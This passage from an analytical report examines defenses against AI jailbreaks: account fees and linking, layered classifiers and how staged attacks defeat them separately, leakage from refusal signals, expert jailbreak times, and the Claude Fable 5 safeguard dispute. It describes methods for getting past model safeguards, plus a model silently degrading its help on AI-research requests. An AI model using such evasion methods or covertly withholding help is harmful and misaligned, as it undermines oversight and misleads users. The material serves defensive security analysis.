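However, the number of flags alone would be a poor rule. With a false positive rate of 0.05%, a popular harmless subject would also collect 20 flags after 40,000 requests. The provider would have to consider the share of requests in the cluster that are flagged, which is about half in the attack and 0.05% in the harmless case. If the attack lands in the same cluster as the popular subject, that share could be too low to stand out.

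Other jailbreaks fall between Best-of-N and decomposition in how hard they are to detect. PAIR's fluent rewrites are harder to distinguish from harmless traffic than scrambled prompts, and an attacker who copies an existing jailbreak may leave no earlier attempts to compare. But an automated search like the UK AI Security Institute's, which used hundreds of thousands of queries, would give a cross-account monitor far more evidence.

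### Linking accounts and charging for new ones

Sun and colleagues conclude that an effective defense needs information or constraints beyond the requests themselves. One option is to make new accounts expensive. The table applies a hypothetical $20 fee to the attacks discussed so far. The split-task figures are the average number of accounts used in the researchers' simulations, which allowed up to five tries per piece.

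| Attack | Accounts needed | Cost in fees |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts with a 0.1% chance each, half of failures flagged, ban at the fifth flag | 69 for even odds | $1,380 |
| The UK AI Security Institute's search, with half of queries flagged and the same ban | 66,000 | $1.3 million |
| 100 answers from a jailbreak that works half the time, under the same ban | 10 | $200 |
| One split task | 3.5 to 5.4 | $69 to $108 |

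A fee could therefore strongly deter a long search for a jailbreak, but would do little against decomposition or a technique that already works. It would also exclude some students and people in poorer countries who now use a free service. A refundable deposit would cost honest users less in the long run, although they would still need the money up front.

A waiting period would require time instead of money. The provider could let new accounts use most of the service immediately but withhold sensitive help until they have some history. Harmless newcomers would eventually get this help, but so would an attacker willing to wait.

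Another option is to link accounts more reliably. Isak and Dressman suggest using payment methods, device characteristics, login tokens and network addresses. Each requires the provider to collect or keep more information about everyone, including those who never do anything suspicious. These links can also be wrong. A university or mobile network may have thousands of people behind one network address, and combining their requests could make them look like one attacker. The harm can be large, since the policy that combined all users' answers blocked more than a fifth of matched requests.

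Checking government identity documents would link accounts more reliably, but it would exclude people without suitable documents and discourage those with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as journalists' sources. The provider would also hold sensitive records that someone could steal. It can limit these harms by checking identity only for its most sensitive capabilities, as verified-access programs do.

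Sun and colleagues also mention privacy-preserving credentials, which in principle let a trusted organization check a person once and issue a digital proof that they are entitled to an account, without telling the provider who they are. If the proof also limited each person to one account, it would directly address the problem of unlinkable identities. But someone would still have to check each person, and an attacker could get around the limit with a stolen or borrowed credential.

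A provider can also restrict what people can do with the answers, which doesn't require knowing who is behind each account. For example, it could let a security tester's agent run scans only inside a sealed test environment, or only on systems the tester has permission to examine. This is most useful when the harm depends on tools the provider controls. If the answer is itself the dangerous information, the user can copy it and combine it with other answers anywhere.

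## Whether layers of defense multiply an attacker's effort

Determined attackers can get past any single defense, so providers use several at once. Anthropic, for example, combines classifiers with safety training, access controls and offline monitoring. Engineers call this defense in depth. They also call it the Swiss cheese model, because every slice has holes but the holes in a stack rarely line up.

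Layering would be very effective if each layer multiplied the attacker's effort. Three mediocre filters that each pass 1 attempt in 10 would together pass only 1 in 1,000. That calculation depends on four premises:

- Each layer stops a share of the attempts that reach it.
- The layers fail independently, so a prompt that gets past one is no more likely to get past the next.
- The attacker has to get past all the layers at once and can't work on them one at a time.
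- Failed attempts teach the attacker nothing about what to try next.

At worst, three filters that each let through 1 attempt in 10 all fail on the same prompts. Together they still let through 1 in 10, so the second and third add no protection.

### Filters that can't block a request alone

A second filter may review only what the first has flagged, in which case an attacker who gets past the first never faces the second. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes cybersecurity safeguards that work this way, with a classifier that reviews what a probe flags, modeled on Cunningham and colleagues' design.

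The table shows how much the arrangement of filters matters if each filter misses 10% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, and if the filters' errors are independent.

| Rule | Attacks that get through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 10% | 1% |
| Two filters, block if either flags | 1% | 2% |
| Two filters, block only if both flag | 19% | 0.01% |

Anthropic's system combines the outputs of its two classifiers, which is more flexible than requiring both to flag. A provider can also set a probe to flag far more than 1% of harmless traffic so that it misses few attacks. But the second classifier mainly saves computation and prevents wrongful blocks, so it shouldn't count as multiplying an attacker's effort by another factor of ten.

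### Filters that fail on the same prompts

When any filter can block a request, the chance that an attempt gets past filters A, B and C is

P(past A) · P(past B, given past A) · P(past C, given past A and B)

The layering argument replaces the second and third terms with each filter's ordinary pass rate. This is correct only if the filters fail independently, and a small overlap in their failures is enough to make the result wrong. In every case in the table, each filter passes 10% of attempts, and every attempt that gets past all three succeeds.

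| How the filters fail | Attempts that get past all three | Attempts for even odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 1,000 | 693 |
| 1% of prompts get past every filter, and failures on the rest are independent | 1 in 93 | 65 |
| On exactly the same prompts | 1 in 10 | 7 |

An adaptive attacker who works out what that 1% of prompts have in common will do even better than the second case suggests.

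Evidence on how much real filters overlap is mixed. On prompts from Anthropic's 2025 red-teaming, the input classifier cut the success rate by a factor of 7 and the output classifier cut the remaining rate by a factor of 4, so the second classifier was worth adding, at least against those prompts. Anthropic's later probe and classifier also tended to make different mistakes.

On the other hand, filters usually have to be smaller than the model they protect, to keep costs and delays down, so they may all have the same blind spots. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which summarizes two years of testing, gives an example. A weaker monitor is little help when an attacker and a capable model converse in a language or code that the monitor doesn't understand. A second weak monitor wouldn't help much either.

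Filters can also share a weakness because they read the same text. A whole-conversation classifier reads the attacker's prompt, so a prompt that misleads the input classifier may mislead it too. An output classifier that reads only the answer avoids this shared weakness.

### Attacking the layers separately

Attackers gain most when they can solve one layer before moving on to the next. If three independent filters each pass 1 attempt in 10, finding a prompt that gets past all of them at once takes 1,000 attempts on average. If the attacker could solve each filter separately and combine the solutions, the effort would add instead of multiply, for an average of 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 attempts.

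McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, tested whether layers of defense multiply an attacker's effort in practice. They protected Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, with an input classifier and an output classifier, both based on Google's smaller Gemma 2 model. They set the thresholds so that the system refused 15% of harmless requests. Few providers could accept that many wrongful refusals, so the test favored the defense.

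A standard attack that rephrases requests persuasively failed on every request in a clearly harmful set, with 40 tries at each. The researchers then developed an attack on each component in turn and combined these attacks. The combined attack succeeded on 71% of the requests, again with 40 tries each, so testing only the standard attack would have greatly overstated the system's security.

The layers still gave some protection. The staged attack did worse on the unprotected model than plain rephrasing did, because the text that misled the classifiers interfered with the text that persuaded the model. When the methods for beating each layer interfere like this, an attacker needs more total effort than the sum of the efforts needed to beat each layer alone.

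In a second experiment, the researchers developed their attack on a copycat system with classifiers based on Qwen3 and then used it on the Gemma system, where it succeeded on 33% of requests. This is also evidence against independence, since text that got past one company's model also got past another's. However, the attack was not completely blind, because the researchers saved time by choosing their best candidates using the target's individual classifiers. They argue that an attacker could do the same through the full system.

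These were small open-weight classifiers, and the output classifier scored only finished answers. Commercial systems often score an answer as the model writes it, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that such scoring would have defeated their second attack. But they report finding vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by working on the components separately, so the problem isn't limited to their test system.

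### Hiding which layer blocked a request

The staged attack relied on knowing which component had stopped each attempt. Claude Opus 4's API disclosed this, and an attacker could infer it for GPT-5 by comparing successive queries. McKenzie and colleagues make four recommendations to providers:

- Make every refusal look alike, whether it comes from a classifier or from the model. When a classifier blocks a request, for example, the provider can have the main model write the refusal.
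- Make response times uninformative. A request that the input classifier stops will normally get a faster response than one that the model has processed, so the provider can run it through the remaining stages anyway.
- Keep the classifiers private. An attacker can practice on a classifier, or a close relative of it, if the provider releases its weights or offers it as a separate moderation service.
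- Make the classifiers different from anything an attacker could practice on, by training them on private data or starting from an unreleased model.

Hiding the response time takes little computation in ordinary use, because the system does extra processing only for blocked requests. It takes more during an attack, when the provider has to run the full system on thousands of prompts it has already decided to refuse.

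Disguising refusals conflicts with two features that make filters more tolerable for users. If the system shows answers as the model writes them, one that stops partway reveals that the output classifier intervened. The provider could hold back each answer until the classifier has scored the whole text, but then every user would have to wait. Falling back to a weaker model causes a similar problem, because an attacker may notice the drop in quality even if the system doesn't announce the switch.

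AI companies also have good reason to tell users about a block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the company notifies users when it blocks a request to Fable 5 and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Without a notice, users might think they were getting Fable 5's best answer. A developer whose application suddenly performed worse could spend hours looking for a bug. Users with legitimate requests would not know to rephrase them, report a mistake or apply for verified access.

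These reasons matter more when a provider chooses to block many harmless requests. Anthropic set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

A provider can give users most of what they need without helping attackers much. A notice can state that the system blocked the request, name the general subject and explain how to appeal, but leave out which component acted and how high the score was. Users have much less need to know whether the input or output classifier was responsible. An attacker would still learn that a classifier intervened rather than the model, which is one of the things McKenzie and colleagues want to hide, but that seems acceptable for a service that has many harmless users and often makes mistakes.

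### What attackers learn from failure

Attackers learn that an attempt failed even when every refusal is identical. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, reports that the automated attack that took 660,000 queries refined its prompts using only the system's external responses. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, the attacker also learned from allow-or-block decisions alone. Hiding which layer blocked an attempt should therefore slow an attacker down, but it won't make the attempts independent guesses.

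A provider can instead use bans and retraining so that failed attempts set the attacker back. This works best when the attacker has to develop the attack on the real system. The version of the STACK attack developed on a copycat system needed only 40 queries per request on the target, so it would leave much less evidence there. If a classifier flagged half of those queries and the provider banned accounts at the fifth flag, 40 queries would use up about four accounts.

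### Barriers along a chain of steps

OpenAI makes a different argument for layering in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6. Severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and the company places safeguards throughout that chain, so if an attacker completes one step, a safeguard should still stop them at another.

Retries weaken this argument, just as they weaken the defenses against split tasks, because an attacker who can repeat each step until it works doesn't have to complete the whole chain without failing. A universal jailbreak weakens it further, because the same technique works on most of the steps.

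The argument is stronger if later steps become harder as evidence builds up. The company 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware past safeguards similar to Fable 5's, and found that the classifiers detected the overall pattern once enough pieces appeared together. None of its attempts succeeded, according to Anthropic. Catching pieces spread over separate conversations also requires monitoring across conversations and accounts.

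### How long experts need

Independent experts' attempts to break a complete system give a better idea of an attacker's total effort than multiplying the pass rates of its separate layers. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that work across a range of malicious requests, for every system it tested for its Trends Report. It reports that these attacks extracted forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

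The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes of expert time on the earlier system and more than 7 hours on the later one, about 40 times as long. The institute attributes general progress to added layers, including new safety training and real-time monitoring, and to faster discovery and repair of jailbreaks.

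The layers may not have multiplied an attacker's effort by 40, because the experts used a publicly known vulnerability on the earlier system but had to develop a new technique for the later one. The 10 minutes therefore leaves out the work someone else did to discover the vulnerability. The comparison also covers only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended subjects.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a 2025 talk, Davies reported that his UK AISI team took about 5 hours to break one model's protections against biological misuse but about 10 minutes to get other kinds of harmful content from the same model. A provider that concentrates its layers of defense on one subject can therefore make that subject much harder to attack while leaving others almost as easy as before. Attack times for recent models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours, though Davies called attack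 time a "pretty rough metric".

UK AISI found that models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks, so smarter models alone don't solve the problem. Davies credits the improvement mainly to companies' investment in defenses, but he expects attacks to become more sophisticated in response.

In UK AISI's 2026 cybersecurity tests, experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI provided, including tasks that an agent carries out over several turns, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

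| System | Subject | Time | What the experts achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system in the Trends Report | Biology | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, using a known vulnerability |
| Later system in the Trends Report | Biology | More than 7 hours | Universal jailbreak, using a new technique |
| GPT-5.5 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak, including agent tasks |
| Claude Fable 5 | Cybersecurity | A few hours | Answers to single questions |
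| Claude Fable 5 | Cybersecurity | About two more days | Some steps of agent tasks, but not reliably whole tasks |

The times for biology and cybersecurity aren't directly comparable. Cybersecurity misuse is probably harder to block without also blocking legitimate work, because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things.

### What the Fable 5 tests found

CNAS cites GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 as examples of a new era in which jailbreaks are easier to find. It reports that UK AISI developed a Fable 5 jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to multi-turn agent tasks within days.

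The system card supports the outline of this account, but CNAS leaves out important limits. The extended jailbreak only "sometimes" enabled several malicious steps, and the testers could not reliably get the model to complete long tasks. UK AISI also called the results interim and warned that the time it took did not measure Fable 5's relative robustness. The testing window was short, and the team had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks.

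CNAS links the new era to the UK AISI technique behind the 660,000-query attack, but the system card describes UK AISI's work on Fable 5 only as a mix of manual and automated methods. The company Trajectory Labs spent about five days applying the UK AISI technique to similar safeguards. It found no universal jailbreak, although it did get some answers to single questions.

On June 30, 2026, while preparing to restore access to Fable 5 after a suspension, Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the model. This is compatible with UK AISI's results, partly because the two organizations define the term differently. In its system card, Anthropic uses it only for a technique that unblocks most or all cyber tasks. UK AISI's definition is broader and might include a technique that gets answers to a range of single questions, although the institute did not call its Fable 5 jailbreak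 universal. Anthropic's statement also covered only what people had found by that date, and expert testing was still under way.

Other tests in the system card suggest that Fable 5's safeguards were hard but possible to break. In a public bounty program, red-teamers made about 100,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. They found two jailbreaks, each for a single, fairly simple task, and no universal one. A private program on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. But participants had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked.

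Anthropic's own automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and its usual safeguards. Trajectory Labs found a way to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser using Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's protections. Trajectory Labs had developed the method on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it.

One outside partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and none worked. But UK AISI's experts developed their own jailbreak and got answers to single questions within hours.

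### Hours, queries and dollars

Expert hours, queries and dollars measure different parts of an attacker's effort, and a defense can raise one without raising the others. The public bounty's 100,000 attempts took an estimated 1,000 hours, or about 100 attempts an hour. If an expert's time costs $50 an hour, each attempt cost about 50 cents. The automated attack that made 660,000 queries cost $330, or about a twentieth of a cent per query, not including the time experts spent inventing the method.

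An attacker can also replace queries with computation. The direct version of the STACK attack took 507 hours of processing on a high-end chip, while the version developed on a copycat system took 15. At an assumed $3 an hour, they cost about $1,500 and $45. The cheaper version also sent far fewer queries to the target but succeeded less than half as often. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an older chip in an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A company searching its own system doesn't have to evade bans or pay for new accounts, so its computing bill is a poor estimate of what an outsider would spend.

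Different layers therefore add to different parts of an attacker's effort. Rate limits slow queries down, and bans make them more expensive because the attacker needs new accounts. Neither matters much to an expert who spends days thinking and sends only a few dozen prompts. Retraining a classifier forces that expert to do new work, but may add only a few hundred dollars to the cost of an automated search.

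Finding a jailbreak and using it can also take very different amounts of effort. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks has one score for how easily an attacker can obtain the technique and another for how much skill and work it takes to turn a known technique into an attack. A jailbreak that took specialists months to discover could be easy for anyone with the instructions to use. If someone publishes it, the expert time that the next attacker needs can fall from months to minutes until the provider blocks the technique.

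## Costs to legitimate users: the safeguards on Claude Fable 5

The safeguards that made Claude Fable 5 hard to jailbreak also blocked many harmless requests, as Anthropic knew they would. The company released the model for general use on June 9, 2026, alongside Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity program. Over the next two months, Anthropic tightened one of Fable 5's filters, loosened another, and published some figures about both changes.

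### The safety margin

Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block any request that doesn't look clearly safe, including many that are probably harmless. A classifier set to make as few mistakes as possible would block only requests that were more likely to be harmful than harmless. Anthropic calls the probably harmless requests it blocks on purpose the "safety margin", and made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

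In an invented example, a filter at its ordinary threshold misses 5% of harmful requests and blocks 1% of harmless security questions. At a lower threshold, it misses 1% and blocks 10%. If the misses are random, an attacker needs five times as many attempts on average, but the filter blocks 1,000 out of 10,000 harmless security questions instead of 100.

A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A trick that makes a request look slightly safer may get a harmless request in the margin past the classifier, but a clearly harmful request still looks harmful enough to block. Anthropic argues that the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June were of this minor kind.

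After the launch, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block. The list has four categories, two of them for "dual-use" work, which can help both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses), writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) | Block |
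| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analyzing malware, security training | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

A false positive rate would understate how much the safeguards hinder security professionals. When the classifier blocks a penetration tester whose client has authorized the work, it is doing what Anthropic intended, so the company wouldn't count the block as an error. Anthropic acknowledges that such work differs from a real attack only in who is doing it and whether they are authorized, and a classifier usually can't determine either from the text of a request.

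### From launch to suspension

When the system flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, it sent the request to a less capable fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's early estimate that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5. This figure is per session, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of requests that Anthropic's experimental classifiers had refused earlier in the year. If 5% of sessions had a fallback, the rate per request would be about 0.5% for ten-request sessions and 0.05% for 100-request sessions. At that rate, someone with 20 sessions a month would have a 64% chance of at least one fallback, if fallbacks were independent across sessions.

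Three days after the launch, Anthropic acknowledged users' complaints that the safeguards were too broad. Another complaint was about safeguards that users couldn't detect. The system card published with the model had disclosed that Fable 5 would identify requests aimed at developing advanced language models and make its help less effective without telling the user. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, describes a "huge outcry" over this policy. On June 11, Anthropic apologized and said that these requests would also visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Willison welcomed the change but thought the company should stop restricting such requests altogether.

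Researchers at Amazon found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government learned of their report. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to CNAS, the department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

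The government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. Legitimate users had lost access to it for almost three weeks, a much greater disruption than an occasional fallback, although Anthropic's other models remained available.

### Two accounts of the same jailbreak

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. The table draws on CNAS's account, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and the company's later announcement that it was restoring access.

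| | US government | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner" | A "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" |
| Evidence | A letter that cited national security without giving specific details, and a verbal account (both according to Anthropic) | Its own tests, in which less capable models found the same vulnerabilities |
| Response | Bar all foreign nationals from the model | Train a classifier to block the technique, without withdrawing the model |

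In its June 12 statement, Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the model had found a few simple, known vulnerabilities. On June 30, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. It tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reported that all of them could produce the same demonstration.

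If those tests are right, the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. But it did get past a safeguard, and writing exploits is on Anthropic's list of high-risk work that Fable 5 should not do. The government may therefore have been concerned that the safeguards had failed, while Anthropic was arguing that the failure had done little harm. The government may also have known of something worse. On June 26, CNAS considered the severity unresolved.

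Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards both before and after the fix and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's agreement carries some weight because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, but this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view.

### A stricter cybersecurity filter and a looser biology filter

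Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone repeating the technique would need at least 69 attempts for an even chance of getting one through. Anthropic says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only this technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would work against someone who changed the technique.

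Claude Fable 5's new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic hasn't said how much more often. Anthropic classifies debugging as benign, so these flags are mistakes, and they can affect programmers who have no interest in security.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because developing a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Harmless biology can closely resemble dangerous work. For example, scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

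Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution, its list of permitted and forbidden subjects, to describe harmless uses in more detail. It consulted internal and external experts and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the August 7 update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. People asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork should have benefited most. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

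Every figure in the next table comes from Anthropic alone.

| Change | Reported effect on legitimate use | Reported effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Launch with a wide safety margin, June 9 | At least 95% of sessions had no fallback | Testers had found no universal jailbreak |
| New cybersecurity classifier, July 1 | More flags on routine coding and debugging, with no figure | Over 99% of attempts with the Amazon technique blocked |
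| New biology classifier, August 7 | About 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks | Classifier still "generally" flags harmful and dual-use research, with no figure |

An 85% drop in fallbacks could mean that the classifier had become more accurate, that Anthropic had made it more lenient, or both. Either change could reduce the number of harmless questions blocked, but greater leniency would also let more attacks through. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at recognizing subtle differences between harmless and dual-use questions, but determining how much of the drop came from accuracy would require comparing the share of harmful requests missed before and after the update.

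Later test results give a small hint of how much the safeguards hinder scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2, a later version of the model, scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks with safeguards on, and that Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. If the two share an underlying model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did, the safeguards lowered the score by less than a percentage point. But for protein design, one of the subjects where safeguards should matter most, Anthropic reports a score only for Mythos 5.2.

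### What is known about attackers' success

No published test compares attackers' success on Fable 5 before and after either change. The experts needed hours to get single answers and days to get parts of longer tasks, but they were working on earlier safeguards, and nobody has reported repeating their work on the new ones.

The best independent evidence comes from FAR.AI's automated search for universal jailbreaks, which found none on Fable 5. FAR.AI published the results on July 29, after the new cybersecurity classifier and before the biology update. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding a universal jailbreak with the same tools would probably cost an attacker more than $14,000. These results suggest that Fable 5 was hard to break in July with attacks that don't adapt, but they don't show whether the new classifier had made it harder.

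Evidence from after August is harder to interpret. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 with adjusted safety interventions. Franco's adaptive attack succeeded more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, which could be because the safeguards were looser or because the two tests used different attacking models.

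Gray Swan, an AI safety company, later found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The finding covers models from a range of companies and includes no separate figure for Fable.

If Anthropic's tests represent ordinary use, the benefit to harmless biology users is therefore fairly well established. The loss of security is unknown and could be close to zero. To measure it, Anthropic or an outside tester would have to run the same repeated and adaptive attacks against the old and new classifiers.

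### Fallback, refusal and silent degradation

Fable 5 has handled flagged requests in three ways: refusing them, falling back to a weaker model and telling the user, and silently degrading the answer, as it initially did for requests about developing language models.

A user who receives a refusal knows that something went wrong and can rephrase the question or go elsewhere, but gets no help. Refusals can be especially disruptive when software is using the model and no one is there to respond. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* tells developers to prepare their programs for refusals, options to retry with another Claude model, and new billing rules. The API falls back to another model only if the developer has set this up.

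Users usually lose less from a fallback than from a refusal, because Opus 4.8 can answer many harmless questions well. How much they lose depends on the gap in capability between Fable and the fallback model. Fable 5.2 still sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. As Fable improves and the fallback model stays the same, users lose more from each mistaken flag. Flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5, which narrows the gap for biologists. But a stronger fallback model also gives more help to an attacker whose request was correctly flagged, so the provider can only use one that it considers safe enough for that subject.

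Silent degradation is the worst of the three for a user flagged by mistake, who might even publish a bad result without suspecting that the system had degraded its answers. The provider also loses user reports, one of its best ways of finding false positives.

Willison quotes Anthropic's argument for hiding these safeguards, and it is a serious one. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust enough takes time. The company said that a hidden safeguard could be narrower, which would let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. But outsiders would have had trouble checking the claim about false positives, because affected users would not have known that a safeguard had been triggered.

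An attacker can learn from either a refusal or a visible fallback that an attempt triggered a safeguard. In the UK AI Security Institute's attack on classifiers, a program added random distortions to a batch of harmful prompts and tried to increase the share that got through. A fallback notice would let such a program measure that share almost without error.

With silent degradation, an attacker would have to judge from the quality of the answer whether a jailbreak had worked. If an attacker comparing two jailbreaks misjudged 20% of the results, a real difference of 10 percentage points in their success rates would look like 6 points, and detecting it would take about 2.8 times as many queries. The attacker could reduce these errors by using test questions that Fable can answer and the weaker model can't. Silent degradation would therefore slow the search but not stop it, which seems a small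 benefit in return for making every user less able to trust the answers.

### Verified access for professionals

A provider can keep a strict filter for the public and relax it for people whose work it has checked. Anthropic blocks high-risk dual-use security work on Fable 5 partly because it lacks controls good enough to limit such help to trustworthy users.

Anthropic now has two programs that give approved professionals more access. Security teams can apply through the Cyber Verification Program for advanced capabilities on models including Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives researchers access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology. Neither list includes Fable, so an approved professional has to switch models instead of using Fable with looser filters. The other model is not necessarily weaker, since Mythos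 5 had the same capabilities as Fable 5.

OpenAI appears to divide its products similarly. Anthropic's comparison of test results uses OpenAI's general model, GPT-6 Astra, for most subjects, but a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, for one cybersecurity test.

Applicants have to give up some privacy, because a provider can't verify a professional without learning who they are and something about their work. Verification is easier for a hospital laboratory or an established security company than for a student, a hobbyist or a freelance researcher who reports vulnerabilities under a pseudonym. Approved accounts would also be worth stealing, because they have weaker filters.

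Fable users give up some privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks and detect misuse. The company acknowledged in June that this policy had hurt its relationship with customers. It has since announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will run automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own systems. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without data retention. This protects confidential work, but it means Anthropic can't search those customers' past requests for signs of a slow or distributed attack.

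### Rating jailbreaks by how hard they are to find and use

The June dispute led AI companies to draft common scales for rating jailbreak severity. With an agreed scale, a government could ask for a fix after a minor jailbreak and reserve suspension for a severe one.

Anthropic outlined the first draft on June 30 and published a fuller version in July, after discussions with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic scores a cybersecurity jailbreak on four criteria:

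- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest rating. Otherwise, the four scores together set a minimum rating, which reviewers can raise but not lower. Anthropic illustrates zero capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else did would have been severe, but every security scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero today.

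Anthropic says the Amazon technique would also score zero, because other models could do the same things. This doesn't independently confirm its position, since Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute and made its own main argument the deciding criterion. But CNAS, which had no such stake, also proposed considering whether the capabilities a jailbreak unlocks are already available elsewhere.

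In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a very similar design that scores jailbreaks from zero to three on four criteria. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The Forum invited comments until December 21 and advised against relying on the framework before then.

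The two likelihood scores separate the work of finding a jailbreak from the work of using it:

| Criterion | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of discovery | Requires very large spending on queries, privileged access or specialized infrastructure | Anyone can look the technique up |
| Ease of deployment | Requires a highly knowledgeable person to keep steering the model | A novice can get the model to carry out an automated attack with little effort |

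The UK AI Security Institute's automated search would probably score low on discovery because it used accounts exempt from bans. If someone published a jailbreak from the search, its discovery score would rise to three, even though the jailbreak had not changed.

Jailbreaks that need many attempts are harder to score. In its first draft, Anthropic scored techniques low on ease of weaponization if they need skilled prompting and many retries, and high if they work on the first or second try. A low score makes sense when a person has to write and judge each attempt, but in Best-of-N jailbreaking a program does both, so 10,000 retries can take less human effort than ten carefully written prompts. The Forum's criterion focuses on human involvement and automation, so the same technique might score high under it.

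Either score could be right, depending on the deployment. The low score suits a provider that makes retries difficult by banning accounts and monitoring across them. If the provider judges each request separately and never closes an account, the high score is a better fit.
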